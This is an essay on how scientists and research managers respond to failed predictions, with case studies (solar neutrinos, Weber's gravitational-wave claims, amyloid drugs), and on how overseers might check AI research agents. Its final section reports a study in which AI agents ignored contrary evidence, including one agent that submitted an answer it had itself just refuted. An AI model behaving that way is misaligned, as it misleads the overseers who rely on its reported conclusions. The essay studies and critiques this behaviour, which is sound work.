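Davis and Bahcall each spent the next decades checking their own work. Davis put small known amounts of radioactive argon into the tank and showed that he could recover them. He kept the experiment running until the 1990s, and the shortage did not go away. Bahcall recalculated his prediction whenever the nuclear data improved, and did not adjust the model to match Davis's results. In the 1990s astronomers checked the model independently by using vibrations of the sun's surface to calculate the speed of sound inside it. The model's values agreed with theirs to within a fraction of a per cent, which ruled out a much cooler core. Detectors in Japan, Italy and Russia,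 built on different principles from Davis's, also recorded fewer neutrinos than the model predicted.

By then the two assumptions that had seemed most likely to be wrong had passed tests they could have failed. In terms of Duhem's problem, each result made the remaining assumption, that neutrinos keep their type, more likely to be the false one. That assumption was also testable. If neutrinos did change type, a detector sensitive to every type should find all the neutrinos Bahcall had predicted.

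The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada could do this because neutrinos react with its thousand tonnes of heavy water in several ways. One reaction occurs only with the type that Davis could detect, and another occurs equally with all types. In 2001 the Sudbury team combined its first results with Japanese data and found that some of the sun's neutrinos had changed type. In 2002, using only its own data, the team found that about 5.1 million neutrinos of all types crossed each square centimetre per second, including about 1.8 million of Davis's type. Bahcall's model had predicted a total of 5.05 million. Eos' *Physics Nobel Winners Also Solved Solar Mystery* explains that the change of type also proved that neutrinos have mass, which the standard theory of particle physics had not allowed for.

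So Davis's measurement and Bahcall's model were both right. Bahcall asks in an essay why the mystery took more than thirty years to solve. Much of that time went into building detectors that could tell the explanations apart. Persisting was safer here than in most research directions, because Davis needed only one tank and a small team, and almost any explanation of the shortage would have taught physicists something about the sun or neutrinos.

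### Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, very faint ripples in space. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first detectors for them. Each was a large aluminium bar, hung in a vacuum, that was expected to ring slightly when a wave passed through it. Noise could also shake a bar, so Weber looked for moments when a bar in Maryland and another in Illinois both responded. In 1969 he announced that he had detected gravitational waves. The two bars had responded together about two dozen times in 81 days, according to Inside Science's *The Man Who Might Have Won a Nobel Prize* (2017).

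Weber reported waves about a thousand times more often than calculations from Einstein's theory allowed. Other physicists took him seriously anyway, partly because his events seemed to peak once every 24 hours, when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. Franklin (2010) points out in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that this pattern should have counted against Weber, because the earth does not block gravitational waves and the peak should therefore have come every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

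Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing. By about 1975, nearly all physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong, and they knew of several specific faults in his work:

- A programming error, which he admitted, had created false coincidences between his detectors.
- He reported coincidences between two detectors whose data came from times four hours apart, so no passing wave could have caused them.
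- He may have chosen his threshold, the size at which a disturbance counts as an event, to get the largest signal. Richard Garwin and James Levine, who ran one of the rival experiments, showed by simulation that this could produce a signal where there was none.
- His method of analysis could not detect test pulses of known energy, while his critics detected them with their own method.

In a joint chapter from 2016, Franklin and Collins quote a physicist who said that Weber would try a dozen ways of combining his data and twenty thresholds for each. This is hearsay from a critic, but if it is accurate, Weber would have made about 240 tries. Noise alone exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 tries, so the chance of at least one such result in 240 independent tries is more than one in four. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still much higher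 than one in 740.

Weber answered his critics in 1976 with data showing a signal over a wide range of thresholds, from about two standard deviations to more than four. The next year, he wrote that he had stopped taking part in processing the data in 1972 and that his group sometimes added fake signals to check that the analysis found them. These were sensible precautions, and Franklin notes that nobody tried to answer the point about thresholds. But Weber also conceded that for long periods his method gave a strong signal while his critics' method, applied to the same data, gave almost none. He inferred that the waves came in longer pulses than his critics expected, but the physicist Ronald Drever had already looked for longer pulses and found none.

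Weber also kept proposing reasons why his bars might be unusually sensitive. In 1970, he suggested that a bar might store energy and release it when a wave struck. Drever's group tested this by feeding very small pulses into a detector for two months, and none became detectable. Weber proposed a special quantum state in 1981 and a new theory of scattering in 1984. Some of these ideas were testable, so they were not empty by Lakatos's standard, but Drever's tests were evidence against the 1970 suggestion. Weber also did not explain why critics who ran his preferred analysis on their own data saw nothing.

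David Douglass, who had set up another bar as Weber's collaborator, was one of the people who gave up. He found a mistake in Weber's work and told him about it. Douglass recalled that Weber had once planned to publish a retraction but never did. Garwin then attacked the claim publicly at a 1974 conference, and he and Weber nearly came to blows.

The critics stopped believing Weber's claim but did not give up on gravitational waves. In a 1978 review, two of them treated the failure to confirm his results as a reason to build more sensitive detectors. Rainer Weiss, who had tried and failed to repeat the experiment, worked on a different design that uses lasers to measure tiny changes in length. LIGO, the detector that grew out of this work, recorded a gravitational wave in September 2015, and Weiss shared the Nobel Prize two years later.

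Weber lost his main funding in 1987, after Garwin wrote to the US National Science Foundation recommending the cut, and he continued with money he raised himself. His widow, Trimble (2017), recalls in her memoir *Wired by Weber* that late in his career he published mostly in minor journals and conference proceedings. Lakatos had said that editors and foundations should treat defenders of degenerating programmes in much this way. Weber died in 2000, still convinced of his claim. He had spent much of his career on it, and other groups had spent years checking it. But those groups also learned to build detectors, and one of the 2017 laureates called Weber the founding father of the field.

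### Did the evidence settle the matter?

Harry Collins, a sociologist who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, argued that the negative results did not force anyone to conclude that Weber was wrong. Physicists trust a detector if it gives correct results, but in this case they did not know the correct result, because they needed a good detector to learn whether the waves were there. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

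Experimenters can check a detector with test pulses, which they know are there, but Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argued that a pulse is a fair test only if it resembles a gravitational wave, which nobody had ever seen. Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept pulses as a substitute. Most of the rival experiments also had critics. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, treats the negative results as ambiguous, since each group could have found nothing either because there were no waves or because it lacked skill. Garwin was the first to say flatly in print that Weber was wrong, and others then did the same.

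The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he calls the community's judgement reasoned even though nobody applied a formal rule. The critics had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They had tried Weber's analysis as well as their own, in case the choice of method explained the difference. Franklin also thought the case was atypical, because physicists can usually agree on what makes a fair test signal.

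Franklin is more convincing than Collins on whether the evidence justified rejecting Weber's claim. Collins is right that the test pulses depended on an assumption about the waves, but two of the faults in Weber's work did not depend on one. A coincidence between recordings made four hours apart is false whatever gravitational waves are like, and so is one created by a programming error. Physicists could therefore show that Weber's procedure was able to produce a signal where none existed, without deciding whose detector was good.

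Collins may still be right about why the dispute ended when it did. Evidence can justify a conclusion before anybody is willing to state it, and Garwin's bluntness probably ended the dispute some years sooner. Collins has denied claiming that the critics behaved irrationally. By 2016, he and Franklin agreed that accepting a result always has a social side, though they still differed on historical method and what particular people had intended.

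An overseer can run the kind of test that exposed Weber's error by accident. The overseer gives an AI research agent data in which the effect cannot exist, such as shuffled labels or mismatched recordings, and checks whether the agent's analysis still finds it. This test takes little computing and doesn't require anyone to agree about the idea.

### The amyloid hypothesis

According to the amyloid hypothesis, Alzheimer's disease begins when fragments of protein called amyloid-beta build up in the brain. Other damage follows, including tangles of a protein called tau. The strongest evidence is genetic. Researchers discovered about three decades ago that some families with early Alzheimer's carry mutations that affect amyloid. If the hypothesis is right, a drug that removes amyloid or stops the body from making it should slow the disease.

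For about twenty years, nearly every such drug failed. In 2010, semagacestat, which blocks an enzyme that helps make amyloid, left patients worse off than a placebo did. Two antibodies, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, failed in large trials in 2012, and solanezumab failed again in 2016.

Defenders of the hypothesis could point to faults in these trials. Some participants had little amyloid in their brains, so they may not have had Alzheimer's. The early antibodies removed only a small part of the amyloid deposits, called plaques. And the patients already had symptoms, perhaps many years after amyloid had started to build up. Critics knew that many old people have plaques but no dementia, and they noticed that defenders made a new excuse after each failure.

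The drug companies made the excuses testable by acting on them. They used brain scans to choose participants with amyloid and to confirm that the drug removed it. Lecanemab, an antibody based on work with a Swedish family's mutation, succeeded in 2022 in a trial of 1,795 people with early disease. After 18 months, patients on the drug had declined by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. The difference was 0.45 points, or 27% less decline. Donanemab, another antibody, had a similarly modest effect in 2023. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

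Defenders can count this as a confirmed prediction. They said the earlier drugs had failed because they removed too little amyloid, and that removing more would slow the disease, which it did. They can also cite a mutation discovered in Iceland in 2012 that reduces amyloid production. Its carriers are less likely to get Alzheimer's, as the hypothesis implies. Their next prediction is that treatment will help more if it starts before symptoms. The donanemab trial TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is testing this, and Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes it as still under way in September 2026.

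Critics apply the same test and reach a different conclusion. They argue that if amyloid drives the disease, removing most of it should slow the decline by more than half a point. A 2026 Cochrane review pooled the results of 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants, and called the effects on cognition and dementia severity "trivial" at 18 months, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*. That October, the antibody sabirnetug lowered amyloid in a mid-stage trial but missed its main goal of slowing cognitive decline, and its maker stopped developing it, according to Walters (2026), in *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*. Simons (2026), in *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer’s Drugs Are a Bust*, cites another study that casts doubt on whether lowering amyloid changes the long-term course of the disease. This is weaker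 support than the review, because Simons writes for a site that campaigns against much of psychiatric drug treatment.

The review's average also needs care, because it mostly reflects trials other than the main ones of lecanemab and donanemab. Those had about 3,500 participants between them, at most about a sixth of the total. A defender can fairly object that pooling drugs that clear amyloid with drugs that hardly do so hides the effect of clearing it, but that doesn't make lecanemab's effect any larger.

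Critics can now also point to a rival drug, diranersen, which reduces the production of tau and showed promise in a mid-stage trial. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 96 weeks patients on one dose had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale, so the comparison group must have declined by about 2.9 points and the treated group by about 1.8. This looks better than lecanemab's 0.45, but the trials differed in length and design, and the diranersen figures are interim results for the best of several doses. Success with tau wouldn't refute the amyloid hypothesis, because under that hypothesis amyloid sets off the damage from tau.

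Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Amyloid might start the disease even if removing it later does little good. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, suggests another distinction by asking whether researchers generalized too quickly from the rare inherited form of the disease to the common form that appears in old age. The trials so far have mostly tested whether removing amyloid helps people who already have symptoms, and it seems to help a little at best. They provide much less evidence about prevention. A funder could therefore reasonably stop paying for new antibodies of the same kind and still pay to finish the prevention trial.

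Even that trial may not end the argument, because if donanemab clears the amyloid in people without symptoms and they decline as fast as untreated people, defenders of the amyloid hypothesis can say that treatment should have begun even earlier. They would be more convincing if they said now how early it must begin. Persistence has taken up a lot of resources, mainly because so many of the biggest companies pursued the same strategy. Yassine finds that convergence striking, though he thinks there was good reason for the original enthusiasm.

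### Who gets remembered

The ulcer and neutrino cases are poor evidence of how often stubborn scientists are right, because people write histories of persistence mostly when it succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 researchers hold on to an idea after it fails, and 50 of them are right. If historians write about half of the successes but only one in a hundred of the failures, readers will hear of 25 researchers who were right and about 10 who were wrong. A success rate of 5% will look like one above 70%. These figures are invented, but some bias of this kind is hard to avoid.

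A failure has to be unusual to become famous, as Weber's was. Writers remember him because gravitational waves turned out to exist and others won a Nobel Prize for finding them. If he had spent thirty years defending a signal from something that does not exist, fewer people would know his name.

Radomski and colleagues write that communities rarely make the opposite error of wrongly abandoning or ignoring a good theory. They list continental drift and Mendel's genetics as examples, along with ulcers. All three theories eventually came back, and a true idea that nobody took up again would not be on the list. The list's shortness is therefore only weak evidence that such losses are rare.

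Hindsight also changes how each choice looks. Palmer's choice of stain seems an obvious blunder now that we know the bacteria were there. But a reader in 1954 would have weighed his 1,180 careful examinations against a small study and a series of claims that nobody could reproduce. The usual account also came largely from Warren and Marshall, who had reason to see Palmer as the obstacle they had overcome. A count of old papers later showed that researchers had lost interest in the bacteria before Palmer's study.

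Accounts of Weber's case also depend on their sources. Franklin worked largely from published papers, while Collins used interviews made at the time, which partly explains why Franklin saw an orderly weighing of evidence and Collins saw a struggle over how to interpret it. Franklin later heard private remarks about Weber that were much harsher than anything in print, and for most episodes only the printed record survives.

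### What still separates the cases

These four cases can suggest what an overseer might look at, provided that the researchers could have seen it at the time. Because the cases were selected, an overseer can't use them to estimate how often persistence succeeds.

The researchers differed most clearly in how they checked their tests. Davis added argon and recovered it. Palmer had no comparable evidence that his stain could show the bacteria, and Weber's analysis missed pulses that his critics could detect. Anyone could have asked for these checks in 1954 or 1974 without knowing the eventual outcome. The checks apply equally to giving up and continuing, since Palmer's unchecked result favoured giving up and Weber's favoured continuing.

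It also mattered who did the checking. Davis and Bahcall each looked for the fault in his own work, though each had a reason to find it in the other's. Later, teams using different detectors and astronomers studying the sun by a different method confirmed both men's results. Outsiders also checked Weber's work, and their results contradicted his.

New predictions separate the cases less sharply. The bacterial theory predicted a cure that the acid theory did not, and the idea that neutrinos change type predicted what a new kind of detector would find. Both predictions proved correct, but only after decades in which nobody had the drugs or the detector to test them. In 1975 the idea that neutrinos change type had no more confirmed predictions than Weber's claims about his bars. But it had a definite test that it might fail and had not failed any yet, while Weber's explanations had already failed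 some of their tests.

The amyloid hypothesis is hard to classify because its predictions have only partly come true. Lakatos's standard depends on whether observation confirms a prediction, not on how large the effect is, but the size matters most to a patient or a funder. The same problem arises when an AI research agent predicts that a repaired method will beat the baseline and it does, but by only a tenth of what the overseer had hoped for. The overseer can avoid arguing over whether this counts as success by making the agent state, before the run, the smallest gain that would justify continuing.

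## Studies of how scientists and research managers react to failure

Psychologists have studied how people react to failed predictions outside the famous cases by giving students invented research problems and recording scientists at work. Economists have analysed records of careers and drug projects.

### Students in invented worlds

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The students could propose other triples, and he said whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, heard that they all fitted and announced the wrong rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule.

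Psychologists took this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. But testing an idea where it should hold is often a good way to find out that it is wrong. Suppose a training method helps on 10 of 100 datasets, and an agent lists ten where it expects the method to help, of which five are correct. Testing a dataset on the list exposes the error half the time, while testing one that is not on the list exposes it only 5 times in 90. In Wason's experiment, every triple that fit the students' first guess happened to fit the true rule too, so testing triples they expected to fit could not show that the guess was wrong.

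In 1977, Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney ran an experiment that was closer to real research. They asked students to fire particles at shapes on a computer screen and work out what stopped them. The first displays suggested that the kind of shape mattered, but the cause was its brightness. When choosing further experiments, most students picked ones likely to confirm their hypothesis over ones that could test an alternative. Telling them to try to disprove their hypothesis made no difference. However, students who saw results that clearly refuted their hypothesis generally rejected it.

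That changed in 1978, when the same psychologists made the invented world much more complicated and let a small group explore it for up to ten hours. Nobody worked it out completely, and students often kept or returned to hypotheses that their own experiments had refuted. This did not always hurt the students. Tweney came to think that a good strategy is to look for support early, while an idea is still taking shape, and try hard to refute it later. He found the same pattern in the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who set aside many early failures while looking for electric currents produced by magnets.

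The students had no careers at stake and no prior knowledge of the subject. The experimenters knew the right answer and the equipment always worked, so any result that contradicted a hypothesis refuted it. In a laboratory, the main reason the decision is hard is Duhem's problem: a failed prediction may be the fault of the hypothesis or of something else in the experiment. In the 1980s, Michael Gorman reintroduced some of this uncertainty by warning participants that some results might be wrong, and some of them used the possibility of error to protect their guesses.

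### A year of laboratory meetings

*How scientists think* describes a year that the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He interviewed the scientists before and after their weekly meetings and recorded the meetings. The recordings were his best evidence, because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed.

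Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, counted the results that scientists reported at twelve of these meetings, four in each of three laboratories. Of 417 results from 165 experiments, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. Failed predictions were therefore slightly more common than successful ones, even though Dunbar had chosen these laboratories for their success.

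The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 failures, or 88%, suggesting, for example, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They then followed up 154 of the failures with further experiments, sometimes with a modified method, and the unexpected result appeared again in 84 cases. After seeing the result again, they gave theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84, or 61%, and blamed the method for 33.

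The follow-ups suggest that blaming the method first was sensible, even if it looks stubborn. In 70 of the 154 cases, nearly half, the surprise did not recur. A scientist who revised the theory after every surprise would have spent much of the time explaining accidents. In interviews, the scientists said they knew how often methods go wrong, which amounts to giving the auxiliary assumptions a low prior.

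The counts cannot show whether the scientists were right, because Fugelsang and colleagues recorded which explanations people offered, not which were true. Sixty-nine of the failures had no follow-up, so if one of them was a real discovery, the data could not distinguish it from a spoiled sample. The study also had no unsuccessful laboratories for comparison, so it cannot show that this way of handling failure made these laboratories successful.

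Dunbar also found that scientists ignored unexpected results early in a project if they contradicted only an auxiliary assumption. They paid attention to early results that contradicted a central assumption of the field, and to any unexpected result late in a project. This is close to the strategy Tweney recommended, though Dunbar's scientists seem to have learned it from experience.

Colleagues contributed much of the reasoning that turned failures into new ideas. At four meetings of one laboratory, expected findings led to 23 exchanges between the presenter and the group, while unexpected findings led to 176, even though slightly fewer findings were unexpected. Of the ten findings that clearly contradicted the hypothesis, eight led somebody to propose a new one. At a meeting of an HIV research group, a researcher drew eleven conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, widened,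 replaced or rejected seven of them. New hypotheses often came from comparisons with a related organism, for example with a similar gene whose function somebody already knew. An agent that works alone gets no such help unless its overseer arranges for something else to challenge its conclusions.

Fugelsang and colleagues tested the effect of repetition under controlled conditions by showing 32 students the records of imaginary patients, one at a time. The students judged whether a red pill made people happy, after reading either a plausible account of how it could, an account with no such mechanism, or something neutral. At first, strong data influenced their judgments less when the pill had no plausible way of working. By the fortieth patient this difference was no longer statistically significant, though students still rated the implausible pill lower overall. With only 32 students, a small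 difference could easily have gone undetected. The students also had to see all forty patients' records, while a researcher who has lost interest can stop collecting data.

### What happens to people who change direction

Most scientists who give up a direction move to another, and the move shows in their publications. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of such moves in about 26 million papers by comparing the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited before. Among papers from 2020, 7.4% of those closest to their authors' past work were in the most-cited 5% of their field, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar decline, and the penalty for larger moves had grown over five decades.

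Scientists usually choose whether to change direction, and those who do may already be doing badly, so Hill and colleagues also looked at events that pushed people to move. When a journal retracted a paper that other scientists had built on, those scientists moved further from their past work, and the impact of their papers fell. This is probably the closest case in the data to abandoning a direction because it failed. But the drop in impact does not show that they should have stayed, since papers on what remained of the old direction might have had even less impact.

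*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), published by The Unjournal, praises the study's data but raises other explanations for its findings, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want. The anonymous reviewer also thought the study should have explored the benefits of moving to a new area more fully. For instance, a paper in a new area may need longer to be noticed.

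*Become a better you* (Yu, 2021) reports an apparently opposite result. Among more than 14,000 physicists, those who changed direction more were more likely to produce work with greater impact than their earlier work. The number of papers they published was unrelated to how far they moved. Both findings can be true, because Hill and colleagues mainly compared papers with other papers, while Yu compared physicists' later work with their earlier work. Physicists whose early work attracted little notice may have had more reason to move and more room to improve, in which case some of the improvement would have come without the move. Neither study recorded why people moved, so both mix those who gave up after failures with those who had simply finished.

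A newcomer's lack of reputation may explain part of the penalty for changing fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty at admission to doctoral programmes, before applicants have a reputation or a network to lose. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from somebody who published in the new field, which suggests that evaluators' doubts matter as well as the applicant's ability. But applicants who changed fields and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to do exceptional work. An AI research agent has no reputation to lose when it changes direction, so the size of the human penalty is a poor guide to how much the agent would lose. It may still need time to learn about earlier work in the new area.

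### After a leader dies

If scientists find it hard to change direction, a field might have to wait for new people to do it. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die. Earlier research gave little support to the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a related idea about ordinary biomedical research. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

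After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among non-collaborators' papers, the number in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed. Many of the new authors came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's main topics but mostly did not build on the star's papers.

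The comparison is unusually good for research on careers, because a death is rarely connected with how well a subfield is doing. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths beforehand, and the main results held for sudden deaths alone. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had blocked outsiders by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader within the leader's own subfield.

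The data contain no record of failed experiments, so they don't show that the stars were clinging to refuted ideas. A subfield can be short of alternatives even when its leading idea is correct, and high citation counts don't prove that the newcomers were right. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields organized differently, such as particle physics with its very large teams. The deaths do show that a respected leader can keep other approaches out without persuading anybody that they are wrong. In Zollman's terms, such a field has lost some of its diversity before the evidence justified the loss.

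### Why drug companies keep going

Drug development produces better records of failure than most research. A company must decide after each phase of human trials whether to pay for the next. Phase I mainly tests safety in a few patients, Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III tests it in hundreds or thousands of people.

In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies, which had many drugs in development, with young companies that had only one or two and had never brought a drug to market.

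| | Established companies | Young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Their explanation is that managers who would lose their jobs, or much of the use of their expertise, if the company stopped gain a private benefit from continuing. Let *p* be the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* the value of the drug if it does, *I* the cost of the trial, *A* what the company could get for the drug by stopping now and *b* the managers' private benefit. The company should continue if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*, but these managers will continue if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*. If *X* is $200 million, *I* is $23.5 million and *A* is zero, the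 company should stop if the chance of success is below about 12%. If *b* is $10 million, the managers will stop only if it is below about 7%.

Guedj and Scharfstein point out that *b* could also represent over-optimism, and they cannot separate the two with their data. Young companies may also start with riskier drugs or run trials less well. Inexperience does not easily explain why the young companies with the most money had the worst results, though the last figure in the table is based on only one drug out of 31. Managers who had to ask investors for more money were more selective. An overseer who releases an agent's budget in stages may get some of the same benefit.

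Barry Staw had found a similar effect in a controlled experiment that gave this behaviour its name, escalation of commitment. In his 1976 study of 240 business students, some chose which of two company divisions should get research money, and others took over a choice somebody else had made. He then told them how the chosen division had done and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had taken over the choice gave it about $9 million. Both groups had the same information, so the difference must have come from having made the first decision.

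The students were spending imaginary money on a problem that took a few minutes to read. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* raises another problem, that different short stories of this kind may bring out different motives. Such stories are therefore weak evidence about how strongly a particular manager would escalate in a real project.

Escalation can also happen where nobody's company is at risk. *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug Sorafenib* reviews trials of a drug that worked against some cancers. Researchers found its successful uses efficiently but kept testing it against lung cancer, breast cancer and glioma, a brain tumour, long after the results became discouraging. Demand from doctors with few other treatments to offer may partly explain this. The finding depends on hindsight, which the review acknowledges by describing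 the attempts as futile "until now".

Persistence sometimes succeeds. *Knee deep in the big muddy* (Drummond, 2015) describes an oil crew in Libya that was ordered home in 1961 after seven fruitless years. The superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the largest oilfields in the world. He was lucky, but drilling ten more feet cost almost nothing, so the decision was better than it looks after seven years of failure.

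### Do criteria fixed in advance help?

In a 1992 laboratory study, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a losing course of action if they had first set a minimum target that would trigger a change of policy if missed. People also invested less when they were judged on how they made decisions rather than on the results. The exercises were short, so nobody had months to find reasons for changing the target.

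Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, reorganized its research in 2011 around five questions, including whether a project had the right biological target and whether the drug reached the right tissue. The share of its drug candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company's own employees reported these figures, and it changed its methods and culture at the same time, so nobody can say how much the questions contributed. A company can also raise its success rate by not starting risky projects.

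A team can commit to a firm criterion and still set it at the wrong level. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* describes a team that planned to continue with a cancer drug only if at least eight of 40 patients responded, a rate of 20%. Simulations of the project's expected value suggested that this threshold was probably too strict. Part of the reason is that, by simple probability, a drug to which exactly 20% of patients respond would fail the test 44% of the time. Lowering the threshold to six patients cuts that to 16%, but a drug with a true response rate of only 10% would then pass 21% of the time instead of 4%. Choosing the number in advance helps stop the team from adjusting it to fit the results, but the team still has to work out the consequences of each kind of mistake.

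Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, warn that setting targets for progress makes failing projects harder to end, because staff push projects forward to meet the targets. They recommend telling people what else the money could do, so that ending a project looks like a gain, and showing staff how their early decisions turned out. This is informed advice, and the paper does not test whether the measures work.

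### Where the findings agree

People in these studies changed their minds most readily when a disconfirming result was clear or recurred. The difficulty comes earlier, when they decide which results to check. In Dunbar's laboratories, scientists usually went straight to the next experiment after a result that fitted the prediction, but searched for faults after one that didn't. Mahoney found the same imbalance in *Publication Prejudices* (1977), when he sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers judged a manuscript more harshly when its results went against their own theoretical views. Some extra suspicion of a surprising result is reasonable, as Bayes' rule implies. But checking only surprising results misses faults that happen to produce the expected result, so an overseer should ask for the same checks on an agent's successes as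 on its failures.

In these studies, people also found it easier to leave a direction they had not chosen. Staw's students gave less to a failing division when somebody else had picked it, established companies dropped weak drugs sooner, and outsiders brought new approaches to a dead leader's subfield. The evidence is strongest for Staw's exercise, where only the choice differed, and weaker for the companies and subfields, which differed in many other ways. Having someone other than the proposer decide whether an idea gets more money takes little effort, and the evidence is enough to justify it. That person should see the raw results as well as the proposer's account, because the proposer will usually have looked harder for faults in the failed experiments than in the successful ones.

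## Controlled tests of whether AI agents follow disconfirming evidence

In the laboratories Dunbar studied, nobody could check whether the scientists blamed the right thing for a failed experiment, because nobody knew the right answer. Researchers who test AI agents can know which conclusion the evidence supports, because they invent the world the agent studies or edit its data. They can also run the same agent on the same problem many times. Most of these tests measure what an agent concludes, not whether it would keep pursuing an idea. But an agent that overlooks the evidence against an idea can't decide sensibly whether to continue with it.

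### Tracing what agents do with their results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes. The agents used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two simple harnesses.

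To study the agents' reasoning, the team turned the written record of each run, called a trace, into a graph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the trace as hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgements about the evidence or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between them, for example from a test to its result, from a result to a hypothesis it contradicted, or from an old hypothesis to its replacement. It had to support every label and arrow with a quotation from the trace. The team then searched the graphs for patterns. A result with no arrow to any later step counted as ignored evidence, and a trace in which no hypothesis led to a revised one counted as having no updating.

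Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and never updated a belief in 71%. They revised a hypothesis after evidence against it in 26%, and used several independent tests to check the same hypothesis in only 7%.

In one of the published traces, an agent noticed a contradiction and then disregarded it. The agent had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which the size of each peak indicates how many hydrogen atoms produce it. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation had six hydrogens at a peak where the real spectrum had three, and the agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. But the six hydrogens follow from the ester's structure, so an inexact simulation can't explain the mismatch.

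According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% figure means that agents ignored evidence at least once. An agent that receives 20 results and has a 5% chance of ignoring each one would do so at least once in 64% of its runs. The labelling rules also count every response from a tool as evidence, even a list of files, which may be why the rate was highest in the procedural tasks (82%) and lowest in the tasks that depend on hypotheses (60%). The 71% figure includes agents whose first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. One of the researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, told Science News that even with clear contrary evidence the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan", which is a stronger claim than these percentages support.

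Using a model as the labeller adds some uncertainty. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels. Such a review catches wrong arrows more easily than missing ones, and the measure of ignored evidence depends on missing arrows. The model was instructed to leave out uncertain arrows. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. Both the instruction and the windows would make agents look more careless than they were.

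The models were also dated when the results appeared in April 2026, and GPT-4o was from 2024. A table in the paper gives the rate of revision after contrary evidence as 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. The text of an appendix gives 4% and 1% for the first two, but the table's figures fit the overall 26% much better. If the table is right, the rates differed by a factor of three even among these models, so the 26% average is a poor guide to current models.

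Ríos-García and colleagues also analyzed what predicts task success. A model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variance their analysis could explain, and the choice of harness accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better harnesses alone can't repair the failures. That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the three models differed greatly in ability while the two harnesses differed mainly in how the agent wrote its requests to tools. Neither harness required the agent to record a verdict on each hypothesis, which the protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) requires. The percentages also don't measure how well an agent treats evidence.

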